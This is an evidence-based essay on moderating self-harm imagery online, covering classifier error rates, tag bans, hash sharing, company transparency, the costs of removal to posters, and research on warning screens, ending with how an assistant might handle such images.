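Companies publish little about their own classifiers. Fortune (2019) reported that Pinterest was using machine learning to find and hide self-harm images by October 2019, but did not say how well it worked. A small academic project from about the same time shows the method and its errors more clearly. In *Detecting Intentional Self-Harm on Instagram*, Scherr, Arendt and colleagues (2019) trained a model to recognise one common form of self-injury, and described it as the first of its kind for social media.

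The researchers combined 600 Instagram pictures, posted between October 2017 and January 2018, in which they had identified an injury by eye, with 600 pictures from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs of many subjects. The model was a convolutional neural network, a type of program that picks out simple features such as lines and colours and combines them, layer by layer, into more complex ones. After each of many passes through the training pictures, the researchers' program compared the model's answers with the correct labels and adjusted the model to reduce its errors. The model learned which features separated the two sets through these adjustments, without a description of what an injury looks like.

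The researchers then tested the model on pictures that they had kept out of the training, half of them showing self-harm. It classified about 87% correctly. The errors were lopsided, because it missed 7% of the self-harm pictures but wrongly flagged 23% of the others. (With equal numbers of each, those two rates imply an accuracy of 85%, so the published figures do not quite agree.)

The test was also easier than moderation would be. The harmless pictures were a random assortment from ImageNet, so few of them can have looked like self-harm. On a real platform, the classifier would also have to distinguish self-harm from accidental injuries, surgical scars, tattoos and stage make-up. In an earlier round of training, the team had included a third group of pictures, which people had posted in connection with self-harm but which showed no injury. Accuracy was only about 81%. Some of the drop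 was to be expected with three categories instead of two, but that round was also closer to real moderation.

Scherr and colleagues next ran the model on 13,132 pictures posted on Instagram over 48 hours in June 2018, under two English and two German tags. It classed between 30% and 42% of them as self-harm, depending on the tag. The researchers report no manual check of these results, and the figures are almost certainly too high, because the model wrongly flagged 23% of harmless pictures in the test. If the error rates from the test held on Instagram, the true shares would be between about 10% and 27%. That is still well above an earlier count by Brown and colleagues, who looked through pictures under a different set of 30 German tags and found injuries or scars in just over 5%.

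Today's classifiers are much better than this one. Companies can train them on far more pictures, and newer models can process a caption together with the image. TikTok says it has started using large language models for moderation, including some that process both images and text. These models should be better at telling a post about recovery from one that encourages self-harm, because the difference is often in the words. But a photograph with no caption gives even a very good model little evidence of why someone posted it.

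### Why most flags can be wrong

When self-harm images are rare, most of the images a classifier flags can be harmless even if it classifies nearly every image correctly. Suppose that people upload 100,000 images, of which 100 show self-harm, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. That would make it far better than the 2019 model. It would flag 95 self-harm images and 1,998 harmless ones (2% of 99,900), so only about 4.5% of its 2,093 flags would be correct.

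The classifier in this example has an overall accuracy of 98%, but software that never flagged anything would score 99.9%, since it would be wrong only about the 100 self-harm images. So the public learns very little when a company quotes a single accuracy figure.

The table shows how the share of flags that are correct changes with the error rates and with how common self-harm is among the images. Every row assumes 100,000 images, and all the numbers except the 2019 model's error rates are invented for illustration.

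| Case | Self-harm images | Caught | Wrongly flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 100 | 95 | 1,998 | 4.5% |
| Higher threshold: catches 80%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 100 | 80 | about 100 | 44% |
| Original threshold, images from a self-harm tag | 10,000 | 9,500 | 1,800 | 84% |
| Error rates of Scherr and colleagues | 100 | 93 | 22,977 | 0.4% |

Raising the threshold cuts the false flags from 1,998 to about 100, but the classifier misses 20 self-harm images instead of five. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on what the company does with a flag. False flags hurt a lot of people if the company deletes the post and penalises the account, but many more of them are acceptable if it only offers the person a helpline number.

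In the third case the classifier is no better than in the first, but it is used where self-harm is common. A company can get the same benefit by combining signals, for instance by giving an image a higher score if it comes from an account that has posted self-harm content before. This makes the company's flags more likely to be correct, but it concentrates the remaining mistakes on people with a history of self-harm, whose ordinary photographs are the most likely to be flagged.

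Human review is the other remedy. In the main example, reviewers would have to check 2,093 flagged images to find the 95 that were flagged correctly. That is feasible, but a large platform receives many times 100,000 images a day. The work is also distressing, which TikTok gives as one reason for leaving more of it to software. Reviewers make mistakes too, and if they wrongly confirmed 5% of the 1,998 false flags, the company would take down about 100 harmless posts, slightly more than the number of correctly flagged ones. The same arithmetic applies to a classifier that scans images people send to an assistant.

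### Changing words and matching copies

Before image classifiers worked well, platforms relied mainly on words. They blocked searches for certain tags or put a warning in front of the results. This is easy to do, but Jonathan Comer, a psychologist who studied self-injury posts on several platforms, told Vice that banning words was like playing whack-a-mole, because users soon replaced a blocked term with another.

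The best-known study of this, by Chancellor and colleagues (2016), analysed 2.5 million Instagram posts from communities that promoted eating disorders, before and after the site restricted some of their tags. Users moved to altered versions of the tags, which became more elaborate over time. Posts under the altered tags attracted more participation from other users and were more extreme, with more references to self-harm. The study could not show that the restrictions caused this. The most committed members may have followed the new tags while others drifted away. If so, the restrictions may have helped the people who left, but a study of the remaining posts would not include them.

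Tag bans can still help prevent accidental viewing, since a child who searches for an ordinary word is less likely to come across the material. But they make it harder to reach the people who use the tags. Comer found that posts about self-injury very rarely included information about recovery, and suggested that organisations post help under the same tags.

Companies have tried to keep up by making the software less dependent on exact words. TikTok says that its systems look for variations on listed keywords, that staff add new terms as they emerge, and that it blocks any tag that becomes overwhelmingly associated with banned content. Image classifiers partly avoid the problem because a picture looks the same whatever its tag. Scherr and colleagues make this argument for their own model, noting that a warning attached to one tag doesn't help someone who sees the same picture under an unrelated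 tag.

Software can also recognise copies of images that moderators have removed. The company can store a hash of each removed image, which is a short string of numbers calculated from the picture. It can then compare new uploads with the hash without anyone having to look at the picture again. Companies have long shared lists of hashes for images of child sexual abuse. In September 2024 the Mental Health Coalition, an American non-profit, launched Thrive, a similar scheme for suicide and self-harm content, with Meta, Snap and TikTok as the first members. A company that removes content can send its hash to the others, which check for copies and apply their own rules. The scheme shares information about the content, not about the people who posted it.

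Matching works well for a video that spreads between platforms within hours, but it can't detect a photograph that someone has just taken of themselves, because no company has seen it before. Thrive is therefore much more relevant to exposure harm from widely copied material than to disclosures, and it should carry less risk of removing someone's first appeal for help. But if one company mistakenly classes a recovery picture as forbidden, sharing the hash could lead other companies to repeat the mistake.

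### What company figures leave out

In October 2019 Mosseri announced that Instagram had acted on more than 834,000 pieces of content in the three months after its policy change, twice as much as before. It had found more than 77% of this before anyone reported it. The total included posts that Instagram had deleted, covered with a warning screen or made harder to find, and Mosseri did not say how many fell into each group. Newspapers and magazines tended to describe all of it as deleted, as *Instagram bans drawings and memes depicting self-harm* (Dawson, 2019) did.

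The doubling could mean that Instagram had become better at finding self-harm content, but it could also have come from the new rule, which had just banned images that the company used to allow, or from an increase in posts. The 77% is even harder to interpret. It is the share of the content Instagram acted on that its software found, so it leaves out anything that neither the software nor a user noticed. If a company acts on 100 posts and finds 77 of them itself, the rate is 77% whether it has missed another ten or another 10,000. The rate would also go up if users stopped reporting posts.

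The prevalence of violations and the error rate of reviewers would be more informative. Prevalence is an estimate of how much of what people view breaks the rules, which a company can make by checking a random sample. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* includes prevalence among its measures for suicide and self-injury, though it relies on Meta's own judgement of what counts as a violation. The Oversight Board has repeatedly asked Meta to assess reviewers' error rates and publish them by country and language. Meta replied that it already tracks how many posts it takes down and later restores, but the Board pointed out that this is different from an error rate. Restorations depend on people appealing, and someone who has lost a post about their own self-harm may not want to appeal.

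TikTok's California filing has a similar gap. TikTok reported that in 2024, over 96% of the content its software removed had no views at the time. That is an achievement if the removals were correct, but the figure combines every kind of violation and leaves out any that the software missed. After a court ruling in a case brought by X, TikTok omitted the breakdown by category that the state law had originally required.

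Digitalt Ansvar (2024), a Danish organisation that campaigns for safer technology, tried to measure from outside what self-harm content Instagram misses. Its researchers set up ten private accounts that followed only one another, five of them registered to under-18s. Over four weekly rounds they posted 81 images and four videos. They made all the material themselves, using special effects so that no real self-harm was involved. The first round consisted of text that mentioned self-harm, and each later round was more explicit, ending with staged scenes of severe self-harm. The accounts also left comments encouraging one another.

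Instagram removed none of the 85 posts, and it did not warn any of the accounts that they had broken its rules or offer them help. The researchers then ran the 81 images through another classifier, which flagged 31 (38%), including 14 of the 16 most explicit. It flagged none of the images in the first round, where the only sign of self-harm was in the writing, which it could not read. Digitalt Ansvar concluded that the technology exists and that Instagram had chosen not to use it.

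The first result is serious because Meta's published rules make no exception for private accounts, and the final round included a kind of image that Instagram had banned in any context since 2019. But the test was small, and Instagram might do better with public posts. The test posts reached only the researchers' own accounts, so no ordinary user could have reported them, and Instagram may give priority to posts that many people see.

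The conclusion about technology is weaker because the researchers tested the second classifier only on their own set of self-harm images, so they did not learn how many ordinary photographs it would flag. A classifier that catches 14 of 16 self-harm images could still produce more false alarms than its reviewers can handle.

Digitalt Ansvar also contrasts its findings with Meta's claim that it finds 99.7% of the self-harm content it acts on before any user reports it. The 85 posts would not have affected that percentage, because nobody reported them and Instagram did not act on them, so both can be true. An audit could also test for wrongful removals by posting content that the rules allow, such as recovery stories and pictures of accidental injuries, and counting how much of it Instagram took down.

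## What removal costs the people who post

Even a removal that follows a company's rules can hurt the person who posted. They may lose a journal, or contact with the only people they have told about their self-harm. Researchers know about these harms mainly from interviews and surveys with posters. They have not established whether people who lose posts go on to self-harm more, or seek help less, than people whose posts stay online.

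### Why people post

In *#Online harms or benefits?*, Lavis and Winter (2020) studied conversations about self-harm on Twitter, Reddit and Instagram. They collected 10,169 posts and 36,934 comments at two points in 2018 and 2019, and interviewed ten young people who had engaged with this kind of content. Peer support was central to the conversations. People suggested ways to resist an urge, praised each other for time spent without self-harm, or just kept someone company. Some gave advice on harm minimisation, which aims to reduce injury for a person not yet able to stop. According to the National Elf Service, a website that summarises mental health research, other users treated graphic posts as cries for help from people too distressed to explain themselves in words.

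Lancellotta (2019), in *Care and Self-harm on Social Media*, interviewed Anna Lavis, a medical sociologist at the University of Birmingham, about why people look for this support online. Lavis said that people who self-harm often feel misunderstood and stigmatised, and that services can be hard to reach, especially at night. She also said that young people who seek out self-harm images or discussions are already self-harming. The Welsh interviews described earlier are mostly consistent with this, but Lavis and Winter found their material through self-harm tags and forums, so they learned little about people who see such posts by accident. They also had to guess users' ages from profiles, slang and topics such as school. They finished collecting posts in January 2019, just before Instagram banned graphic images, so their study describes what posters stood to lose from the ban better than what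 happened to them afterwards.

Some people post as much for themselves as for others. The 2021 review by Marchant and colleagues includes interviews with 17 people who made creative work about self-injury. They wanted to express themselves, make sense of what had happened, hold off urges, and find and support people like them. The 52 forum users in the same review often took photographs to keep as a memory and as proof, and published them to share the experience or to give and receive help. In the 2022 Swansea survey, 39.2% of respondents had at some time kept a separate account about mental health or recovery from self-harm.

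Other young people can be less sympathetic. In *#BeSeen*, Dekel, Marchant and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 people aged 16 to 24 who had never shared a self-harm image. Sixteen were refugees or asylum seekers. Several interviewees thought that people who share such images want attention, while others thought they want help and do not know how to ask for it. These interviews are poor evidence of why people post, but they show the kind of judgement that might lead someone to confide in strangers online.

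People who post about self-harm often get sympathy. In the German study of Instagram described earlier, Brown and colleagues sorted 6,651 comments on self-harm posts. About 23% were empathetic, 12% asked the person to stop and 7% offered help. Another 7% were abusive. Only 33 comments (0.5%) complimented the injury or the picture, though sympathy can also reward self-harm.

### Losing other people's support

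*Conformity of Eating Disorders through Content Moderation* (Feuston, Taylor and Piper, 2020) describes in unusual detail what it is like to lose posts and accounts. The researchers interviewed 20 adults who had experienced removals, and observed posts on Instagram, Reddit and Tumblr for two years. Eating disorders are related to self-harm, and people with either condition often face stigma and hide what they do, so those who self-harm may well react to removal in similar ways. But some eating disorder communities also share pictures that idealise thinness, so the findings may not apply to self-harm in every detail.

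One interviewee, whom the researchers call Dani, lost her Tumblr blog and with it a few people who used to tell her she was not alone. She said she became depressed because she had nobody to talk to. In November 2018 Reddit banned several eating disorder communities at once. One former member wrote that they had been trying to recover, and that the ban made them want to go back to harmful behaviour. Another missed members' advice to each other about getting through a hard day. The moderator of a community that Reddit left online, but put behind a warning and hid from search results, said it almost stopped gaining members.

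These interviews and observations show that some people lose support they valued and blame their distress on the loss. They cannot establish how common this is, because Feuston and colleagues recruited people who had experienced removals, and someone who was not bothered by a deleted post had less reason to volunteer. The researchers also say they wanted to draw attention to a group that others had overlooked.

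For self-harm, the evidence is more indirect. *Exploring the Therapeutic Affordances of Self-Harm Online Support Communities* (Coulson, Bullock and Rodham, 2017) surveyed 94 members of such communities, who described connection with others as one benefit. Rachel Moseley, a psychologist at Bournemouth University, told the Science Media Centre that she feared new regulation might stop lonely people from finding others with the same difficulties. In the Swansea survey, 79.4% of respondents thought that restrictions could make someone feel bad or isolated. These are reasonable grounds for concern, but none of these researchers tracked people before and after a removal.

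### Removal as punishment

People can take the removal of their post or account as a judgment of them, even though the company may consider it routine. Marie, another of Feuston and colleagues' interviewees, found losing an account embarrassing and felt punished although she had done nothing wrong. Grace was trying to regain weight when she posted a selfie that Instagram removed. She believed it was removed because she looked too thin, and this left her feeling "unworthy to be seen". An assistant's refusal might have a similar effect, which a later section considers.

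Marchant and colleagues believe their Swansea survey was the first study to ask people with a history of self-harm about the policy changes of 2019. They asked respondents whether a platform had ever censored or removed their posts, and how helpful or harmful this had been at the time.

| Reason or type of post | Had a post censored or removed | Found it harmful or extremely harmful | Found it helpful or extremely helpful |
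|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm content | 12% | 59% | 8% |
| Visible healed scars | 21% | 90% | 1% |
| Recovery, awareness or positive mental health | 21% | 87% | 3% |

The last two columns give shares of the people who had lost a post and answered the follow-up question, 579 for self-harm content and a little over 1,000 for each of the other types of content. These shares measure opinion, and they have some weaknesses. The question covered blurred posts as well as deleted ones. Respondents classified their own posts, and a moderator might have seen encouragement in what the poster considered a recovery story. People also tend to remember the removals that upset them.

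Nearly a third of those who lost posts over self-harm content said the removal was neither helpful nor harmful, compared with about a tenth of those who lost pictures of scars. Many people seem able to accept that a platform will not host some of what they post, but they seem much more hurt when it removes posts about their recovery or pictures of their bodies.

Poor explanations probably make this worse. Eleven per cent of respondents had had an account suspended under rules about self-harm. Only about a third of them said the platform had clearly told them why, and 76% found the suspension harmful or extremely harmful. Someone who gets no explanation may suspect the people around them. When Dani lost a private Instagram account, she used a second one to accuse her followers of reporting her. She later stopped talking to people who posted about eating disorders because she feared someone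 would find her account and report it.

Of the 20 people Feuston and colleagues interviewed, only Grace had an account restored, although an appeal might give people a chance to explain. Instagram made Grace agree to remove every post that broke its rules and stop posting that kind of content.

### Losing a personal record

Dani and another interviewee, Andrea, compared their posts to a diary. When Andrea was starting to recover, she reread old posts and saw that her intrusive thoughts had become less frequent. Most interviewees had not saved copies elsewhere, so deletion destroyed the record. Even if a photograph survived on someone's phone, its date, its caption and the replies from friends would be gone.

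The evidence about self-harm is similar. Some people in the focus groups that helped design the Swansea survey used their accounts as journals and were sad when platforms removed their posts. In the survey itself, 84.6% said they would like to be able to keep a post for themselves when a platform removes it from public view. They were stating a preference about a feature they had not tried, and the figure does not measure how many people have lost something they valued.

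Companies could prevent this loss more easily than any of the others, because a copy that only its owner can see does not harm other viewers. A graphic copy could still harm the owner by bringing back memories of self-harm. Companies could meet most of the need by returning the words, the replies and any non-graphic pictures.

### Moving to less moderated places

Some people respond to a ban by going elsewhere. Feuston and colleagues watched members of the banned Reddit communities join other sites. One interviewee opened a new Instagram account immediately after losing her old one, and then had to find her followers again. Others stayed but posted less, or posted milder content.

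Removing posts may drive people to places with fewer rules and more extreme posts. Some of the young people interviewed in Wales preferred Tumblr, partly because they thought it was less moderated than other sites. A few said the freedom to see severe images there had made self-harm seem normal or had made their own self-harm worse. But they were describing what attracted them to Tumblr, and may not have been banned from any other site. Chancellor and colleagues' study of altered Instagram tags, described earlier, does not settle whether bans make such communities more extreme. There is good observational evidence that people move after a ban, but much less evidence that moving makes them worse.

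In the Swansea survey, only 9.9% of respondents said the 2019 restrictions had changed what they posted, while 34.9% said the restrictions had changed what they saw. But the survey included people who may never have posted about self-harm. The researchers also found many respondents through social media, so people who had left for obscure forums would have been less likely to take part.

Moderation can also change a community even when its members stay. Feuston and colleagues describe a Reddit community whose volunteer moderators removed members' advice and closely supervised anything about harm reduction. The researchers link this to the fear that Reddit would close the community. Bad harm-reduction advice can be dangerous, so some caution is sensible. But one interviewee said such advice had protected her health during a period when she could not stop, and a blanket ban would leave someone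 like her with less protection.

### Healed scars

A person with healed scars may have stopped self-harming years ago. Their scars still show in holiday and wedding photographs, and they may not want to discuss them. If a platform removes these photographs, it restricts how that person can appear in public as well as what they can say about self-harm.

Some of the scar pictures that Instagram blurred or removed in 2019 accompanied stories of recovery, and Gizmodo reported that users protested with a hashtag about the censorship of their skin. Members of the Swansea focus groups cited school prom pictures that a platform had marked with a warning because scars were visible. In the survey, 89.1% of respondents thought that censoring, blurring or marking a post could draw more attention to the person who posted it, so even measures milder than removal can embarrass someone.

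Many people are ashamed of their scars before any platform intervenes. *I can't escape my scars, even if I do get better*, an analysis of therapy sessions with depressed adolescents, found that they talked about scars both as something shameful and as confirmation that their suffering was real. One girl called hers "shameful and horrible". *Voices for change*, a paper on the role of people with lived experience, cites an analysis of personal blogs in which scars played an important part in resisting stigma. Neither analysis shows what happens when a platform removes a picture, but removal could plausibly confirm the shame or undo an attempt to overcome it.

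Healed scars may be less triggering than graphic pictures, but they can still harm viewers. *Self-Harm and Suicide-Related Content on TikTok* quotes a user who had seen other people's scars and felt that their own were not "bad enough". This can happen even when the people in the videos mean no harm. The same picture can be a record of survival to its owner and a painful comparison to a viewer, so a moderator or classifier cannot settle whether to remove it just by examining it more closely.

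*Digital mental health and hidden support* analyzed TikTok videos from self-injury communities and found that 18% showed healed injuries and only 0.8% showed blood. If other platforms are similar, a ban on showing scars would affect many times more posts than a ban on graphic images.

One patient in the study by Bye and colleagues posted against sharing pictures of self-harm but treated visible scars as different from fresh injuries. The evidence mostly supports that distinction. Nearly everyone whose pictures of scars are removed says the removal hurts them, and it spares viewers a weaker trigger than a graphic image. Limiting who sees the pictures, as Meta's current rule does, is easier to defend than deleting them.

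### The case for removal

Losing a group can also spare its members harm. *Examining the Relationship Between the Use of a Mobile Peer-Support App* summarises research in which online communities discouraged professional help or led members to feel they had to keep injuring themselves to belong. Members' accounts of the benefits can also be misleading. *Effectiveness, acceptability and potential harms of peer support for self-harm*, a systematic review, lists both advice on hiding self-harm and advice on getting treatment as information that people valued. A parent or doctor would probably consider the advice on hiding it harmful.

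Giving support can also be hard. Some of the young people in Lavis and Winter's study felt overwhelmed, blamed themselves for not helping enough, or found that helping set off their own urges to self-harm. All this weakens the claim that removal deprives people of effective care. But people who lose the group may still be self-harming and now have nobody to tell, so they are not necessarily better off without it.

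A second argument for removal is that posting harms other people even though it helps the poster. Moseley, who worried about cutting people off, also described barriers that keep most people from ever self-harming, including never having thought of it, disliking the sight of injuries and believing that others would disapprove. Posts that treat self-harm as understandable could weaken these barriers in a viewer, but that acceptance may be what comforts the poster. A platform cannot offset the harm to the viewer against the comfort to the poster, particularly when the viewer is a child who did not choose to see the post. However, this is a reason to limit the audience, and it justifies deletion only where a platform cannot do that reliably.

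Although the Swansea respondents worried about isolation, about half of them thought the 2019 restrictions had made social media safer. A company that relaxed its rules on graphic images for the sake of people who self-harm would be ignoring the views of many of them.

The third argument is that people can support each other without graphic images. In *When “Self‐Harm” Means “Suicide”*, Lind, Razi and colleagues analysed adolescents' requests for help on a peer-support website. They found no enthusiasm for self-harm and no specific descriptions of methods, though many posts were about suicide. The researchers suggest the site's rules may explain the absence of encouragement, but the site may also attract different people than Instagram or Tumblr do. In Bye and colleagues' study, one patient used plain text on a black background to tell friends about a recent crisis.

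This seems right for most people. The exception is someone who posts a picture because they cannot find the words. Some of the users Lavis and Winter observed believed that some people do this, but nobody knows how many. A platform that removes the picture should treat it as a possible request for help, because the friends who might have responded will no longer see it. The argument also doesn't support removing recovery stories or pictures of healed scars, because they are not graphic.

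### What research could settle

Several of these disputes are about facts. Companies could find out whether removal leads people to lose contact with friends, leave for other sites or self-harm more. For example, they could compare people whose posts scored just above a classifier's threshold for automatic removal with those whose posts scored just below it. The two groups should be very similar, so a later difference between them would probably be due to the removal. The researchers would have to survey both groups, with their consent.

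Testing the remedies would be simpler. A company could randomly offer some users a private copy of a removed post, or a clearer and kinder notice, and ask everyone a few weeks later how they were. Neither change would expose viewers to anything new, so the ethical objections to experiments on self-harm images would mostly not apply.

Research can show how often pictures of scars upset viewers and whether a caption about recovery makes a difference, but companies still have to make value judgments when they write a rule. They have to decide how much distress among viewers would justify asking someone to hide their skin, and whether a struggling adult's need to be heard should outweigh the risk to a teenager who comes across the post. They should explain those decisions openly instead of claiming that the evidence requires the rule.

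## Blurred images and warning screens

Platforms use warning screens mainly for images they consider upsetting but not bad enough to remove, such as pictures of healed scars. A screen might stop people from seeing an image by accident, discourage them from looking on purpose, or prepare them for what they are about to see. Experiments suggest that screens do prevent some accidental viewing, but most people click through them, and the warning does not seem to make the image less distressing.

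### How the screens work

Instagram began using the screens in 2017 for subjects other than self-harm. *Recent Instagram Changes Aim to Create a Safer Platform* describes them as a blur over images and videos that users had flagged. The examples Instagram gave to Inverse, an online magazine, were posts about animal abuse and humanitarian crises. On 4 February 2019 Fortune reported that Adam Mosseri had promised to extend the screens to self-harm images. The company's own statements were less clear about the scope. In an undated notice for Safer Internet Day, which falls in early February, Instagram said that screens would cover some self-harm content from that week. But when Mosseri announced the ban on graphic images on 7 February, in *Changes We’re Making to Do More* (2019), he wrote only that Instagram might blur the non-graphic ones. By September, according to *Tightening Our Policies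 and Expanding Resources to Prevent Suicide and Self-Harm* (Davis, 2019), the company had decided to put screens over images of healed scars to avoid "unintentionally promoting self-harm".

Someone scrolling through Instagram at that time would see a blurred picture and the words "This photo contains sensitive content which some people may find offensive or disturbing", with no description of what the picture showed. They could tap once to uncover the picture or scroll past it.

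Those words also appeared over photos of people who had recovered. *Instagram Bans Cartoons and Drawings Containing Self-Harm and Suicide Imagery* (Gifford, 2019) quotes a woman called Sarah, who had posted a picture of herself smiling, with healed scars on her arm. "It's a photo of me", she wrote, and asked whether Instagram would label her for the rest of her life. Much of her complaint is about the wording, and Instagram could have kept the blur without suggesting that her arm was offensive.

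Meta now shows pictures of healed scars only to adults, behind a warning screen. Earlier versions of its rule had the screen but no age limit, so teenagers could click through. Now they don't see the image at all, provided Meta knows their real age. This protects them better than a screen would, but it means that a 16-year-old cannot share such a picture of their own recovery with friends of the same age. Facebook's *Introducing Sensitive Content Control* (2021) explains that Instagram has a separate setting for how much sensitive content people see, and that under-18s cannot choose the most permissive option. X's *Suicide and Self-harm policy* allows non-graphic pictures of scars in a recovery context without any restriction.

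### Preventing accidental viewing

A screen prevents accidental viewing almost by definition, so researchers need to measure how many pictures stay covered. In *A nervous wait* (2023), psychologists asked 263 American adults (average age 35) to browse a mock Instagram feed for up to five minutes. The feed mixed pleasant, neutral and negative photographs, and a screen covered every negative one. On average, participants came across about 20 screens and uncovered 70.7% of them.

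Participants left nearly 30% of the negative pictures covered. Without the screens they would have seen all of them, so this is a real reduction, although the researchers present the result as a failure because most people looked. Some of the reduction may not have been due to avoidance. About 8% of participants took less than a second, on average, to uncover an image or move on, so they may have skipped screens just to finish the task.

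The photographs came from a general collection used in research on emotion, not from self-harm posts, and the participants were adults. Nobody has measured how much accidental viewing the screens prevent among children, whom platforms often most want to protect. Screens also don't cover pictures that neither software nor a moderator has identified.

### Deterring deliberate viewing

There is much better evidence on whether screens put people off looking. *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat* (Bridgland, Bellet and Takarangi, 2022) reports two studies. In the first, about 80% of Instagram users said they would uncover a screened image if they came across one. In the second, about 85% of participants uncovered an image when given the choice. People with more severe symptoms of conditions such as depression were no more likely than others to leave it covered, although they are among the people the screens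 are meant to help.

*To look or not to look* (Simister, Bridgland and Takarangi, 2024) tested whether curiosity about covered pictures wears off after the first few, by placing a series of screened pictures among ordinary ones. Most people uncovered the first, and many kept uncovering them. In the mock feed used in *A nervous wait*, part of the same project, about half of the participants uncovered every screened image they reached. Again, more vulnerable people were no more likely to avoid the images.

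Participants in an experiment may uncover blurred images because they think they are supposed to. The researchers who ran the mock-feed study excluded 34 people who gave this reason. But they had also told all participants to expect questions about the pictures, which gave the rest a reason to look too. Bridgland makes a similar point in an interview with the psychology news site PsyPost, calling laboratory studies "inherently coercive".

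Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes her team's next study, in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a week-long diary of the warnings they came across in daily life and how they responded. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning chose to view the content, mostly out of curiosity. Those with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), anxiety or depression were no more likely to avoid it. The Independent reports that the warnings included text and video notices as well as blurred images, and quotes a participant who said, "Sometimes my brain wants to be triggered". The diaries covered warnings about any subject, not just self-harm, but they suggest that the earlier results were not merely a product of the laboratory.

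Bridgland suggests that warnings can make content more tempting. The diary study cannot show this, because it did not compare the same posts with and without a warning. Experiments that made this comparison have produced mixed results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings* (Bridgland, Jones and Bellet, 2023) found that warnings either had no effect on whether people engaged with the material or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to. There is therefore only weak evidence that warnings attract people, and hardly any that they deter them.

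One reason may be that the screens are so vague. Simister (2024), in *Beyond the blur*, asked people why they had uncovered images, and the reason they endorsed most strongly was wanting to know what was underneath. When she added information about the picture to the screen, people uncovered it less often. *Adding brief content-related information to sensitive-content screens* (2024) reports that a detailed description made people more anxious than an ordinary screen, but a brief one did not. Even so, when participants in that research could uncover a single image, most did, with or without a description.

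A description might affect someone who self-harms differently. Most of the young people interviewed in Wales said images were their main reason for going online in connection with self-harm, so a label that named the subject could help them find such images. It could also help someone in recovery avoid them. An experiment with people who have self-harmed could compare a vague notice with a short, neutral description, without showing participants the images.

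People may choose more cautiously before there is a particular image to be curious about. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, ran a randomised trial in which more than 3,650 UK adults chose settings for sensitive content. When the settings were detailed enough for people to make separate choices, more than seven in ten used them to reduce what they would see. The trial measured which settings people chose, and they might change them later, but it suggests that many people who would click through a warning screen would still prefer to see less of this content.

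### Softening the impact

A warning could still be useful if it prepared people for what they were about to see. Two further experiments in *A nervous wait* tested this. In one, 203 people looked at pleasant and neutral pictures in a mock feed. About half of them also saw 20 warning screens that they could not remove, and the others saw 20 plain grey panels. The warning screens made people more anxious (an effect size of 0.39, small to medium) even though they saw no upsetting pictures, while anxiety hardly changed among those who saw the grey panels.

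In the other experiment, 220 people saw 20 negative photographs, and half of the participants saw a warning screen for five seconds before each one. Anxiety rose sharply in both groups, by about the same amount. The evidence that the screens made no difference was moderate for anxiety, at about six to one, and weak for negative mood, at about two to one. Everyone had learned from the consent form that they might see graphic images, so even the group without screens had some warning, which might have hidden a small benefit of the screens. Participants also couldn't choose whether to look, as people on Instagram can.

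The meta-analysis by Bridgland, Jones and Bellet similarly found that warnings reliably made people feel worse while they waited to see the material, but had no effect on how they felt after seeing it. *A nervous wait* reports that the second finding came from 12 experiments and also held for people with a history of trauma and probable PTSD. The Association for Psychological Science's *Caution* notes that previous work concentrated on trauma and PTSD, which leaves an important gap. Bridgland expects that people with depression or eating disorders could react similarly, but wants to study this further. The general result may also not hold for people who self-harm, since a picture can give some of them an urge to self-harm as well as upset them.

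Telling people how to manage their reaction to an image might work better than a warning alone. In *Including cognitive emotion regulation instructions on sensitive-content screens reduces distress* (2025), researchers trained participants in distraction and in reappraisal, which means thinking about a picture in a less upsetting way. Participants then viewed negative images behind screens, some of which carried an instruction to use one of these techniques, and reported less distress after the images with instructions. A second study randomly assigned people to receive distraction instructions or none, and the instructions again reduced distress. These results are promising, but participants could probably guess what the instructions were meant to achieve, and people scrolling quickly through a feed may ignore them.

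The 15 social media users interviewed for *Understanding Social Media Users' Perceptions of Trigger and Content Warnings* generally viewed warnings positively, though they understood and used them in different ways. Warnings can be worth giving as a courtesy, but a platform expects too much of them if it relies on them to protect vulnerable people.

### Moderators who have to look

Content moderators are paid to judge images and can't skip the blurred ones, so a blur is useful to them only if it reduces distress without making them worse at the job. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, tested this with online workers who sorted images into categories such as sexual, graphic and safe. One group saw the images unblurred, and two saw them with a medium or strong blur that they could not change. Three more groups started with a strong blur. One could reduce it with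 a slider, one could click to reveal small areas permanently, and one could reveal small areas briefly by moving the mouse over them.

The medium fixed blur reduced the workers' accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and the strong one by about 27. Workers who could adjust the blur were about as accurate as those who saw the original images. Das and colleagues also concluded that adjustable blurring reduced the emotional impact of the work, perhaps partly because people find it easier to cope when they have some control. But each worker sorted only nine images, three of them graphic, so the study provides little evidence about the effect on someone who does this all day.

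In an earlier trial by Karunakaran and Ramakrishan, viewing images in shades of grey improved the mood of moderators at Google. Blurring irritated them, even though they could see the original by moving the mouse over it. It is therefore uncertain whether blurring helps professional moderators feel better, but there is a good case for letting them choose.

Other filters keep more of the picture. *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (Sarridis, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2023) tested five filters on 107 people, mostly journalists and human rights investigators. A filter that turned a photograph into a grey drawing reduced negative feelings by about 30%, and 97% of participants could still tell what the picture showed, compared with fewer than 7% when the whole image was blurred. The comparison between filters is rough because this part of the study seems to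 have used a different photograph for each one, and some of the original photographs were more upsetting than others.

### When the sender already has the picture

The sender already knows what the picture shows, so blurring it in the conversation would do little except suggest that the assistant's makers find it distasteful. Sarah felt labelled by a screen that Instagram put between her and strangers, and a person could feel much the same about a screen over a picture they sent themselves.

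Screens make more sense for pictures that the assistant provides. Someone who asks how scars fade might be shown a photograph from a web search that they did not expect. The assistant can first describe the results in a sentence, giving the information that Instagram's screens leave out, and ask whether the person wants to see them. It should leave graphic images out of its results, because most people would probably say yes if asked.

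The case for a warning screen is even weaker when the assistant generates the image. Platforms use screens as a compromise between viewers and the person who wants their post to stay up. A generated image has no such person behind it, so the assistant should not make an image that would need a screen because of the self-harm it shows.

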